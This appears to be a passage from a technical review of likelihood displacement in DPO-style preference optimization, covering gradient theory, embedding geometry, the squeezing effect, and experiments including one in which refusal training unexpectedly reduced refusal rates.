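Both conditions seem to be common. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that the two gradients typically have a positive inner product during fine-tuning, and Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger. One likely reason is that improbable tokens have larger gradients than probable ones. In the model with separate logits, a token's gradient approaches zero as its probability approaches 1. If this is right, DPO itself can make the imbalance worse, because it makes the rejected response less probable. A longer rejected response can also have a larger gradient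 because its log-probability has more terms.

### Both responses fall along the maximum-margin direction

A model with two parameters can show the second outcome. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for the chosen response and (2, 1) for the rejected one. Then g⁺ · g⁻ = 2, ‖g⁺‖² = 1 and ‖g⁻‖² = 5. A DPO step changes the chosen log-probability by C(1 − 2) = −C and the rejected one by C(2 − 5) = −3C. The margin grows by 2C even though both responses lose probability.

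The step points along g⁺ − g⁻ = (−1, −1). If the gradients stay fixed, this is also the maximum-margin direction, since there is only one pair. Other directions would treat the chosen response better, but they produce a smaller margin for the same distance travelled:

| Direction | Chosen, per unit of distance | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −0.71 | −2.12 | +1.41 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
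| (1, −3) | +0.32 | −0.32 | +0.63 |

The margin per unit of distance is the normalized margin, and margin bounds are tighter when it is larger. In this example, maximizing the normalized margin requires lowering the chosen response's probability. The implicit bias of gradient descent therefore does not prevent displacement, and more training in the same direction continues it.

Swapping the two gradients gives (2, 1) for the chosen response and (1, 0) for the rejected one, and the changes are then +3C and +C. This is the third outcome, in which both responses become more likely even though training should discourage the rejected one.

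The long GPT-2 Medium run by Sasaki and Sato happens to have nearly the proportions of the first example. Behind its widening gap are two falling averages:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −247.2 | −280.5 | −308.3 |
| Rejected | −258.9 | −334.5 | −436.9 |

The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 and that of the rejected ones by 178, or 2.9 times as much. A drop of 61 made a typical chosen response less likely by a factor of more than 10²⁶. This run was far longer than usual, but *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also shows both log-probabilities falling on HH-RLHF after the 410-million-parameter Pythia model switches from SFT to DPO.

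Other losses use the same two gradients but can weight them differently. If d⁺ and d⁻ are the weights, the parameters change in proportion to d⁺g⁺ − d⁻g⁻. In the example, the chosen response's probability stops falling once d⁺/d⁻ reaches 2, and the rejected response's probability starts rising once the ratio exceeds 2.5, so only ratios from 2 to 2.5 avoid both problems. The ratio is always 1 for DPO and IPO. For SimPO, it is the length of the rejected response divided by the length of the chosen one. For SLiC, it is 1 + λ while the margin is below the threshold and the chosen response serves as the target.

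### Evidence from summaries

To see how common synchronized changes are, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They trained for one epoch with each of several losses, using β = 0.1 for DPO, and tracked the log-probabilities of held-out pairs. Under every loss, the log-probabilities of the two responses tended to rise and fall together from step to step. The margin grew both in a run where the two responses ended up more likely and in one where they ended up less likely.

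The overall trends differed between losses mostly as the weights suggest. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses fell, and the rejected response's fell further. The average log-probability per token also fell for both responses under SimPO and a version of IPO that averages over tokens. Losses with an extra term for the chosen response, such as SLiC, consistently raised that response's log-probability.

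These runs show that the pattern is widespread, but they are a weak test of the formulas. Yuan and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity of the gradients for this dataset, but a prediction also requires the ratio of the gradients' lengths. The formulas also describe one step on one pair, whereas each step here used 16 pairs and the curves come from pairs outside the training set.

### Which tokens cause the fall

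A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so some tokens may contribute more to the fall in probability than others. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that are identical except for one token in the middle. Nothing changes before that token, and at that token the chosen response gains at the rate 1 − π⁺ + π⁻, as in the model with separate logits. The falls in probability come from the later tokens, which are the same in both responses.

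This happens because the same token now follows two slightly different contexts. The proof treats the logits at each later position as shared between these contexts. Following earlier work, it also assumes that the shared token is at least as probable after the chosen beginning as after the rejected one, and that every other token is at most as probable.

Suppose the next shared token has probability 0.9 after the chosen beginning and 0.6 after the rejected one, with a single alternative token making up the rest. The two gradients are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.4), which point in the same direction, but the rejected one is four times as long. The token's log-probability therefore changes by C(0.02 − 0.08) = −0.06C in the chosen response and by C(0.08 − 0.32) = −0.24C in the rejected one. If the differing token added 0.8C to the chosen response's log-probability, fourteen shared tokens like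 this one would subtract 0.84C, and the whole chosen response would lose probability.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with a task of labelling short statements as positive or negative. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response the opposite one. They varied only the wording around the label:

| Format | Example of a chosen response | Chosen log-probability |
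|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive." | rose |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment." | fell |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | fell further |

The gradients also fit the explanation. In the single-token format, the cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients soon became negative and stayed negative. With a suffix it was positive, and higher for the longer suffix. The researchers also compared the gradients token by token in a fourth format, which had identical words before and after the label. The gradients for the two labels had a negative similarity, while those for some of the identical words had similarities close to 1.

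However, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the measured gradients in both suffix formats satisfied the inequality's condition for the chosen response's probability to rise, yet it fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. Interference between pairs is another possible cause. The task has only two responses, so "Positive sentiment" is the chosen response for one statement and the rejected response for the next, and the formula for a single pair leaves out the effect of the other pairs. The experiment supports the claim that shared words after the difference make displacement worse, but it doesn't show that the size of g⁺ · g⁻ determines whether displacement happens.

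### When a response wins more often than the model expects

Kim and colleagues define a response's true winning probability as the average chance that judges prefer it to an opponent from the data. The model also implies a winning probability, which is the average of σ(reward margin) over the same opponents. According to their theorem, a DPO step raises the response's probability if the true value is higher than the implied one and lowers it if the true value is lower. For a finite dataset, the share of comparisons that the response won replaces the true value.

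At the start of training every reward margin is zero, so the implied winning probability is 50%. Suppose a dataset contains all six pairs among four responses to one prompt, and the labels follow a single ranking. The third-best response wins only one of its three comparisons, which is below 50%, so the first step lowers its probability even though it is the chosen response in one pair. Some displacement therefore follows from the labels, and part of a fall in the average chosen log-probability can come from mediocre responses that are chosen in some pairs but rejected in more.

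The condition can't explain displacement in the more common case where each response appears in a single pair. Each chosen response has then won its only comparison, and its implied probability of winning is always below 100%, so the theorem implies that every chosen response gains probability. This follows from a simplification in the proof, which keeps only the effect of a response's own gradient on itself and drops the products with other responses' gradients, setting g⁺ · g⁻ to zero in the notation above. According to the theorem, a response outside the data also doesn't change, but even with fully separate logits, a token outside the data changes by C(π⁻ − π⁺) because the probabilities must sum to 1.

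The dropped products matter in the paper's experiment. For 64 prompts, Kim and colleagues collected a chosen and a rejected response, an unrelated third response, and a close paraphrase of the chosen one. They first took one gradient step on each pair separately, starting from the same model each time. The chosen response's probability rose, the rejected one's fell, and the unrelated one's barely changed. The probability of the paraphrase, which wasn't in the training pair, also rose. They then took one step on all the pairs together, and many of the chosen responses lost probability.

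Adding up the effects of all pairs in a batch gives the change for the chosen response of pair i:

Δ log π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Cⱼ gᵢ⁺ · (gⱼ⁺ − gⱼ⁻)

The term with j = i is the entanglement formula for a single pair. The other terms are the influence of the rest of the batch, and together they can outweigh the pair's own term. If a pair's own term is +1 and each of 63 other pairs contributes −0.02, the total is −0.26 and the chosen response loses probability. Another pair's term is negative when the chosen response's gradient has a larger inner product with that pair's rejected gradient than with its chosen gradient. This is plausible if rejected gradients generally have larger norms.

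In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the pairs' own terms were mostly positive, so the fall in probability came from other pairs. Razin and colleagues observed a fall even when training on a single pair. Their runs lasted many steps and often used responses with similar meanings, whereas Kim and colleagues took a single step on responses that GPT-4o had written to contrast with each other. Avoiding pairs of similar responses would therefore address only one of the two causes, because updates for other prompts can still lower a chosen response's probability.

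## Where the lost probability goes

The preference loss doesn't depend on which responses gain the probability that the chosen and rejected ones lose, so the way the model computes its probabilities must explain which ones gain it. One of the two main accounts uses the geometry of the model's internal vectors to predict the gains, and the other uses how likely each response already is.

### Hidden embeddings and token unembeddings

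The matrix that turns a hidden embedding h into logits has one row per token. The row for token z is its unembedding, W_z, and the token's logit is W_z · h. Unlike h, W_z is the same in every context. Directions among the unembeddings often correspond to meanings. For example, one direction might run from disagreement to agreement.

Razin and colleagues analyse a pair of one-token responses in a model where training can change both h and the unembeddings. Write W⁺ and W⁻ for the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. A DPO step moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻. It also adds a small multiple of h to W⁺ and subtracts the same amount from W⁻. Leaving out a common positive factor, the logits change at these rates:

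| Token | Rate of change of the logit |
|---|---|
| Chosen | W⁺ · (W⁺ − W⁻) + ‖h‖² |
| Rejected | W⁻ · (W⁺ − W⁻) − ‖h‖² |
| Any other token z | W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻) |

A token gains probability if its logit rises faster than the average logit, where the average weights each token by its current probability. The chosen token's logit rises less when its unembedding aligns more with the rejected token's, making W⁺ · W⁻ larger. Among the other tokens, those whose unembeddings align best with W⁺ − W⁻ gain the most. If such tokens are already fairly likely, they raise the average and further reduce the chosen token's probability. The squared lengths of W⁺, W⁻ and h help increase that probability, so aligned unembeddings alone don't guarantee a fall.

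### Why preferring "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes"

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and the first coordinate of each unembedding runs from disagreement to agreement. Let h = (0, 1), so that the second coordinate is simply the token's logit. Training prefers "No" to "Never":

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Rate for the logit | Rate for the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
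| "No" (chosen) | (−1, 2) | 0.67 | 2 | −0.9 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−4, 0) | 0.09 | −13 | −15.9 |
| "Yes" | (3, 1) | 0.24 | 11 | +8.1 |

The difference W⁺ − W⁻ is (3, 2). "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" points towards agreement, and "Yes" lies further in that direction. The logit of "No" rises more slowly than the average rate of 2.9, so "No", the chosen token, loses probability while "Yes" gains it. Razin and colleagues often saw "Yes" gain probability in real models trained on this preference.

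In this example, the difference is almost perpendicular to the unembedding of "No", at an angle of 83 degrees. The researchers often found a large perpendicular component in real models too. They offer this as the reason probability can move to tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

If "Yes" were the rejected token instead, the difference would be (−4, 1). The log-probability of "No" would rise at a rate of 3.8 and that of "Never" at 12.8, while that of "Yes" would fall. The largest gain would go to "Never", which agrees with the chosen token, "No".

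Preference pairs for other prompts can also redirect probability. Suppose another pair prefers "Sure" to "Maybe", and on the current prompt the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02. If the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have an inner product of 1, training on the other pair contributes 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 to the rate for "No" and +0.92 to the rate for "Sure". A preference pair can therefore lower the probability of "No" without containing it. This requires a positive inner product. Razin and colleagues found one for every two prompts they checked from one persona in Anthropic's collection, in all three of their models.

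### Longer responses and the CHES score

In longer responses, all positions share the same unembeddings, so a change at one token of the rejected response affects every token of the chosen one. The strength of each effect is the inner product of the two hidden embeddings times a coefficient between −2 and 2, which is the inner product of the prediction errors at the two positions. A prediction error is a vector with a 1 for the actual token and zeros elsewhere, minus the model's predicted probabilities. When the coefficients are positive, similarity between the chosen and rejected responses' embeddings lowers the chosen response's log-probability, and similarity among the chosen response's own embeddings raises it.

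Razin and colleagues found that most of the coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets. Setting all of them to 1 gives the CHES score:

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score should mean more displacement. The formula has the same form as g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖², whose sign determines whether a small step on a single pair lowers the chosen response's probability. The score takes less compute because it needs only a forward pass through the model and no gradients.

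Suppose the chosen response has the hidden embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to H⁺ = (1, 1). A rejected response with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has H⁻ = (2, 2), which gives a score of 4 − 2 = 2. A rejected response with (1, 0) and (−1, 1) has H⁻ = (0, 1), which gives a score of 1 − 2 = −1.

Long rejected responses tend to get high scores simply because they add more terms. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses are positive. A length-normalized version of the score corrects for this by replacing the sums H⁺ and H⁻ with averages, which reduces the score of the three-token response above from 2 to 0.17.

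### What the embedding theory leaves out

The theory treats every hidden embedding as a separate vector that training can adjust freely. In a real network, all the embeddings come from the same weights, so a step that moves one also moves the embeddings of similar prompts. The theory also assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theory gives a probability's rate of change at one moment, but not how far the probability will eventually fall.

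The CHES score sets the coefficients to 1, which discards a lot of information. If a token has probability 0.9 and there is only one alternative, the coefficient of that position with itself is 0.02. For a token with probability 0.1, it is 1.62. The score weights both positions equally, although the second coefficient is 81 times as large. It also omits the terms that depend on the unembeddings, so a positive score doesn't by itself predict a fall in probability. The score is better suited to comparing pairs within a dataset.

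The score doesn't indicate where the probability goes either. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in any other response, but they don't know which signs its coefficients usually have. They do know that a response gets an extra push up if it begins like the chosen response, and an extra push down if it begins like the rejected one. Beyond that, they leave open where the probability goes for longer responses.

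### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) observed that all the responses they tracked became less likely during DPO, including paraphrases of the chosen ones. To find out where the probability went, they separately studied the part of the update that makes the rejected response less likely.

The analysis covers one-token responses and keeps the hidden embedding fixed. Let pᵢ be the probability of token i and p⁻ that of the rejected token. A step of size s lowers the rejected token's logit by s(1 − p⁻), which is almost s if the token is unlikely. It raises every other token's logit by s · pᵢ, so a token with probability 0.70 gets ten times the increase of one with 0.07. The softmax then makes the probabilities sum to 1, so tokens whose logits rose only slightly can lose probability. For a small step, a token gains probability only if pᵢ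 > (Σⱼ pⱼ²) − p⁻, where the sum is over all tokens.

The table shows one step of size 1 against token D, starting from two different distributions:

| Token | D unlikely: before | After | D likely: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| D (rejected) | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

When D starts at 0.02, a token needs a probability above 0.52 to gain, and only A exceeds that. D has little probability to lose, so most of A's gain comes from B and C, which training never targeted. When D starts at 0.50, the threshold is below zero, so all the other tokens gain.

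Ren and Sutherland call this flow of probability towards the most likely token the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They also report that the effect is generally stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected token is less likely. Raising the largest logit is the most effective way to increase the softmax's denominator, which lowers the probability of every token whose own logit doesn't rise enough to compensate.

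DPO often meets these conditions. In a fixed dataset, rejected responses usually come from people or other models, so the trained model may give them low probability from the start, and training lowers it further. The DPO gradient shrinks as the reward margin u grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that it shrinks too slowly when σ(u) is between about 0.8 and 0.99. The paper studies models that process images as well as text. The gradient weight is still 40% of its initial value at 0.8 but only 2% at 0.99, so the argument is more convincing at the lower end of that range.

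To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland measured the log-probability of the most likely token at each position, given the prompt and the chosen response up to that point. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) reports a similar rise when random words replace the chosen response as context. But the researchers identified the most likely token again at each measurement, so the rise shows that the distributions became more peaked, not that the tokens most likely at the start gained probability.

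### When the push on the chosen response cancels the squeezing

DPO also raises the chosen token's logit, which cancels the squeezing in Ren and Sutherland's one-token setting. As in the model with separate logits, only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change, so the chosen token always gains probability. If B is the chosen token in the example where D starts at 0.02, a small step lowers the log-probability of A by 0.18s instead of raising it. Razin and colleagues conclude that the squeezing effect doesn't fully explain displacement.

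Ren accepts that the effects cancel in a single step but argues that squeezing builds up over longer responses. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their tokens follow different contexts, so the two pushes no longer cancel exactly. Ren argues that other prompts add to the imbalance, because a chosen response gets a strong upward push only from its own pair, while the rejected responses of all the other pairs squeeze the distribution.

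In a small experiment, Ren trained a model with a 16-token vocabulary to predict each token from the one before it, using fixed random embeddings and random chosen and rejected sequences. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the predicted distributions flatter. Adding rejected sequences of the same length, with an equally strong push against them, made the distributions more peaked. This supports the claim that the pushes don't cancel across many contexts. But the experiment tracked only the shape of the distributions, so it doesn't show whether the chosen sequences lost probability.

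### The squeezing effect as curvature

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the squeezing effect in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes in a given direction. They also keep the hidden embedding fixed. They track the residual, which is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the labelled token, and split it into components along the main directions of curvature in the space of logits. A small step multiplies each component by

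1 − η‖h‖²λ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction. In ordinary training, η is positive, so the residual shrinks, fastest where the curvature is high. Pushing a rejected token down is equivalent to using a negative η. The residual then grows, again fastest in the directions of high curvature.

In the four-token example with D at 0.02, the three curvatures are 0.33, 0.11 and 0.03. The direction with curvature 0.33 raises A and lowers the other tokens, mainly B. With η‖h‖² = −1, one step multiplies the residual's component in that direction by 1.33 and the other two components by 1.11 and 1.03. The fastest-growing component therefore favours A, the token that was already most likely.

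Luo and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a three-class classifier. They trained it on class 0 and then used a negative learning rate on class 1. Classes 1 and 2 lost probability, and only class 0 gained.

The paper attributes the squeezing effect to this growth along high-curvature directions. The growth is probably another description of the same effect rather than its cause, because the curvature matrix in the paper's setting depends only on the current probabilities. This description can't predict that a different token will gain the most probability, but it shows how all the tokens change together and suggests modifying the optimizer to counteract the growth. The analysis also treats the push against the rejected response separately, so the cancellation in one-token pairs limits this account too.

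### Where the predictions differ

Applying both accounts to the example of "No" and "Never" gives opposite predictions for two of the three tokens. The table shows the rates of change in log-probability:

| Token | Embedding theory | Squeezing effect |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| "Never" (rejected) | −15.9 | −1.3 |
| "Yes" | +8.1 | −0.2 |

The squeezing effect should raise the probability of "No", because it is the most likely token apart from the rejected one, while the embedding theory predicts a rise for "Yes", because its unembedding aligns with W⁺ − W⁻.

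The accounts agree when the most likely token also aligns well with that difference. They disagree most about unlikely tokens that align well. The embedding theory predicts the same growth in such a token's log-probability whether its probability starts at 0.1 or 0.0001. Under the squeezing effect, an unlikely token should lose probability unless the rejected token was likely. For long responses, only the squeezing effect gives a definite prediction, which is that the most likely token in each context gains probability.

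The one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues favour the embedding theory. In the cases they report, the chosen token's average probability was between 0.65 and 0.99 before it fell, so it was usually the most likely token. The squeezing effect alone would have raised that probability further.

It is harder to tell which theory the evidence from longer responses supports. The squeezing effect predicts more peaked distributions, but they don't contradict the embedding theory. That theory's formula for long responses contains the same prediction errors that produce squeezing, and it adds the movement of the hidden embeddings, which Ren and Sutherland hold fixed. The theories therefore overlap, and squeezing could matter more at later positions, where the chosen and rejected responses have different contexts.

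Nobody appears to have tested the accounts directly against each other. Ren and Sutherland consider Razin and colleagues' conclusions consistent with their own. Luo and colleagues use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" for the same phenomenon, although the first term describes where probability goes and the second describes a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. Researchers could test the accounts by ranking all tokens before training, once by probability and once by alignment with W⁺ − W⁻, and then checking which ranking better predicts which tokens gain probability. They would need prompts on which the rankings differ. After a yes-or-no question, for example, "Yes" may rank high on both.

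## What experiments on likelihood displacement measured

Four papers from early 2024 reported that chosen responses can lose probability. Researchers did not yet have a theory to explain this, and the papers suggested different causes. Later experiments tested some of the proposed causes, and a few measured whether the drop in probability makes a model behave worse.

### The first reports

In February 2024, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues suggested in *Smaug* that likelihood displacement comes from pairs of responses with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes of wording turn one response into the other.

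Two months later, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, reported two DPO runs in which the probability of the chosen responses moved in opposite directions. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, both the chosen and rejected responses lost probability. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. They attribute the difference to the larger model's capacity and to the data. UltraFeedback often pairs responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the two responses differ more in meaning.

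The runs differ in model, dataset and starting point, so comparing them can't separate these causes. Capacity alone doesn't prevent displacement, since Yuan and colleagues saw both responses lose probability in a Mistral model of the same size trained on summaries. The evidence about the amount of data is clearer. Tajwar and colleagues trained with IPO on a toy problem and varied the number of prompts. The chosen responses gained probability with few prompts and lost it with many, as one would expect if updates for different prompts interfere with each other.

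*From r to Q* (2024) traces the fall to the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. The argument rests on an identity. If responses y come from the reference model, then

average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is positive whenever the two models differ, so any change to a model lowers the average log-probability of the responses it used to write. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training moves them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The most common response has gained, but the weighted average of the three log-changes is −0.09. If fine-tuning has already taught the model to imitate the chosen responses, they resemble its own samples, and their average should fall too.

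A run with Pythia 2.8B on the TL;DR summaries fits this account. When DPO followed fine-tuning, the rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, but without fine-tuning the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero. Tajwar and colleagues object that the condition seldom holds in practice, because both responses in a pair often come from the reference model. The identity then limits only their joint average, so the chosen responses could still gain if the rejected ones lost more. The identity holds for every change to a model, good or bad, so such a fall isn't in itself a sign of damage.

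Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw the fall in a much larger model, Llama-2-70B-Chat. They sampled solutions to problems in GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Under DPO the chosen solutions lost probability, especially if the model had first been trained to imitate them, as the identity predicts. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

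| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Imitating the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Imitating the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with a term that raises the chosen solution's probability | 73.1% |

DPO improved the model even though the chosen solutions became less likely, but the improvement was smaller than with plain imitation. With the added term, the chosen solutions became more likely and accuracy was much higher. Pang and colleagues suggest that the difference in probability may help explain the difference in accuracy.

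More papers have since reported likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses falling sharply on test data as well as in training, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that describe the phenomenon.

### One prompt and one-token responses

Razin and colleagues removed several of the suspected causes by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompts came from the part of Anthropic's persona collection about whether ends justify means. They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B briefly to answer with words such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never", then ran DPO for 100 steps. They repeated this with ten random choices of prompt for each model and pair of tokens, and discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so unstable training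 can't explain the results.

The chosen token's average probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96, depending on the model and the pair. Each figure is the largest fall between any two training steps, so the fall is measured from a peak that training itself may have produced. The table shows the tokens whose probability had risen most in OLMo-1B since the start of training. The sign ␣ marks a leading space, and a word with a leading space is a different token from the same word without one.

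| Steps | "Yes" preferred to "No" | "No" preferred to "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Yes" +0.87 | "Yes" +0.40 |
| 25 | "Yes" +0.42, "␣Yes" +0.41 | "␣no" +0.90 |
| 100 | "␣Yes" +0.60, "Yes" +0.18 | "␣No" +0.44, "␣no" +0.40 |

In the left column, the probability of "Yes" rose steeply, then most of that gain shifted to another spelling of the same word. This displacement is benign, and after 100 steps the chosen token was still more probable than at the start. In the right column, a model trained to prefer "No" first put much of its probability on "Yes", which is a catastrophic shift. Twenty steps later, nearly all the probability was on spellings of "no", so the harm in this model depended on when training stopped.

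Razin and colleagues also ran DPO on base models without fine-tuning them first. The chosen token's probability still fell by 0.10 to 0.99, so prior fine-tuning isn't necessary for the drop. Tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning were among those that gained the most probability in two of the six combinations of model and pair, both with Gemma-2B. Under IPO, the chosen token's probability fell by 0.01 to 0.87, and such tokens were among the largest gainers in four of the six combinations, so a fixed target margin didn't prevent catastrophic shifts.

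### Ranking pairs by CHES score

The next experiment tested whether the CHES score, which measures how similarly a model represents the two responses in a pair, identifies the pairs that cause displacement. For each of the same three models, Razin and colleagues scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and formed five subsets of 512, centred on the lowest score, the three quartiles and the highest score. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch, or 16 steps, and measured how the log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

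In all three models, the order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by severity of displacement. Chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring subset and lost a lot in the highest-scoring one. A random ordering of five subsets has a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, so three matches are unlikely to be luck. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

The researchers then formed subsets by edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues had proposed, and by the similarity of the last hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement. In almost all of these subsets the chosen responses gained probability, and the few losses were small. Edit distance is therefore a poor general guide, though it could still matter in datasets of near-identical responses.

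It's less clear how much of the CHES score's success comes from the embeddings, because long rejected responses raise the score and can also cause displacement through their larger gradients. In one low-scoring pair for Llama-3-8B, the chosen response is a 508-token crab bisque recipe, and the rejected response is 16 tokens long and contains no recipe. A ranking by difference in length would have shown how much the embeddings add, but the comparison didn't include one.

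### When refusal training reduced refusals

Displacement had its most alarming effect in an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it was the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

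After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on the test prompts were similar. The data contained no examples that rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety, so the usual trade-off between the two can't explain the result.

Refusal rates probably fell because both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and Llama's two responses were nearly the same refusal. After training, it wrote the email. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one wording of a refusal to another, but making the rejected wording less likely can also make the model less likely to refuse at all, much as training against "Never" lowered the probability of "No". Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals also tended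 to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Refusal rates fell both when the researchers trained only on pairs with two refusals and when they trained only on pairs with two non-refusals.

The experiments tested three remedies. One added a supervised term that raises the chosen response's probability. Another replaced the models' own responses with a refusal and a non-refusal that a variety of other models had written and human raters had labelled. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability on the training pairs.

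| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO, human-labelled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |

In the last row, which covers the filtered pairs, Gemma's chosen responses lost more than three quarters as much log-probability as in the original run, yet the model refused more often. Displacement was still severe, but the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. The fall in chosen log-probability is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and a developer who watches only that number would rank the filtered run far below the one with the supervised term.

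Some details of the comparison call for caution. The training set had about 370 prompts, so the filter kept only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. None of the four conditions used a random subset of the same size, which would show how much of the benefit comes from using fewer pairs. The runs on human-labelled responses used one-fifth the learning rate of the others, because the researchers chose the highest rate that kept training stable for each dataset.

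Discarding 95% of the data would lose useful information in other settings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) challenges the practice of filtering out pairs that are difficult or cause displacement. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a curriculum method that keeps the difficult pairs outperformed two losses designed to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. That experiment used general instruction data, where a pair that causes displacement can still contain useful information, whereas two almost identical refusals contain very little.

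### How often displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign on general instruction data, because developers have used DPO successfully on such data for years. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), by contrast, calls displacement a critical issue. Several experiments support Razin and colleagues. On AlpacaFarm, where Tajwar and colleagues saw both responses lose probability, DPO still improved the model's reward more than imitating the chosen responses did. In *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO improved performance while both log-probabilities fell. The model had generated the responses itself, and the paper interprets the fall as a sign that the model was moving away from its earlier output. The identity above implies that a model can't change without some fall of this kind.

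Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, investigated when a fall in the likelihood of chosen responses begins to harm performance. They trained Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC's, with six settings for each. Throughout training, they recorded the average log-probability per token of held-out chosen responses. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

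The best results often came at moderate likelihoods. A curve with a single bend fit the relation between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with errors 24% smaller for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B model. Under DPO and IPO, runs with excessively large margins between chosen and rejected responses got worse after about 1,000 steps. Unlike win probability, accuracy on factual questions rose with the likelihood of the chosen responses. A developer who cares most about recall therefore has more reason to prevent displacement than one who wants varied, open-ended answers.

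Shi and colleagues also propose a warning sign based on the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is highest when the tokens are equally likely. If the probability of a token from the chosen response falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, while a single alternative has the remaining probability, the entropy rises from 0.88 bits to 1 and then drops to 0.47. The early rise goes with more varied answers, and the later drop means the alternative has become the more likely token. Under DPO and IPO, entropy often began to fall when win probability peaked.

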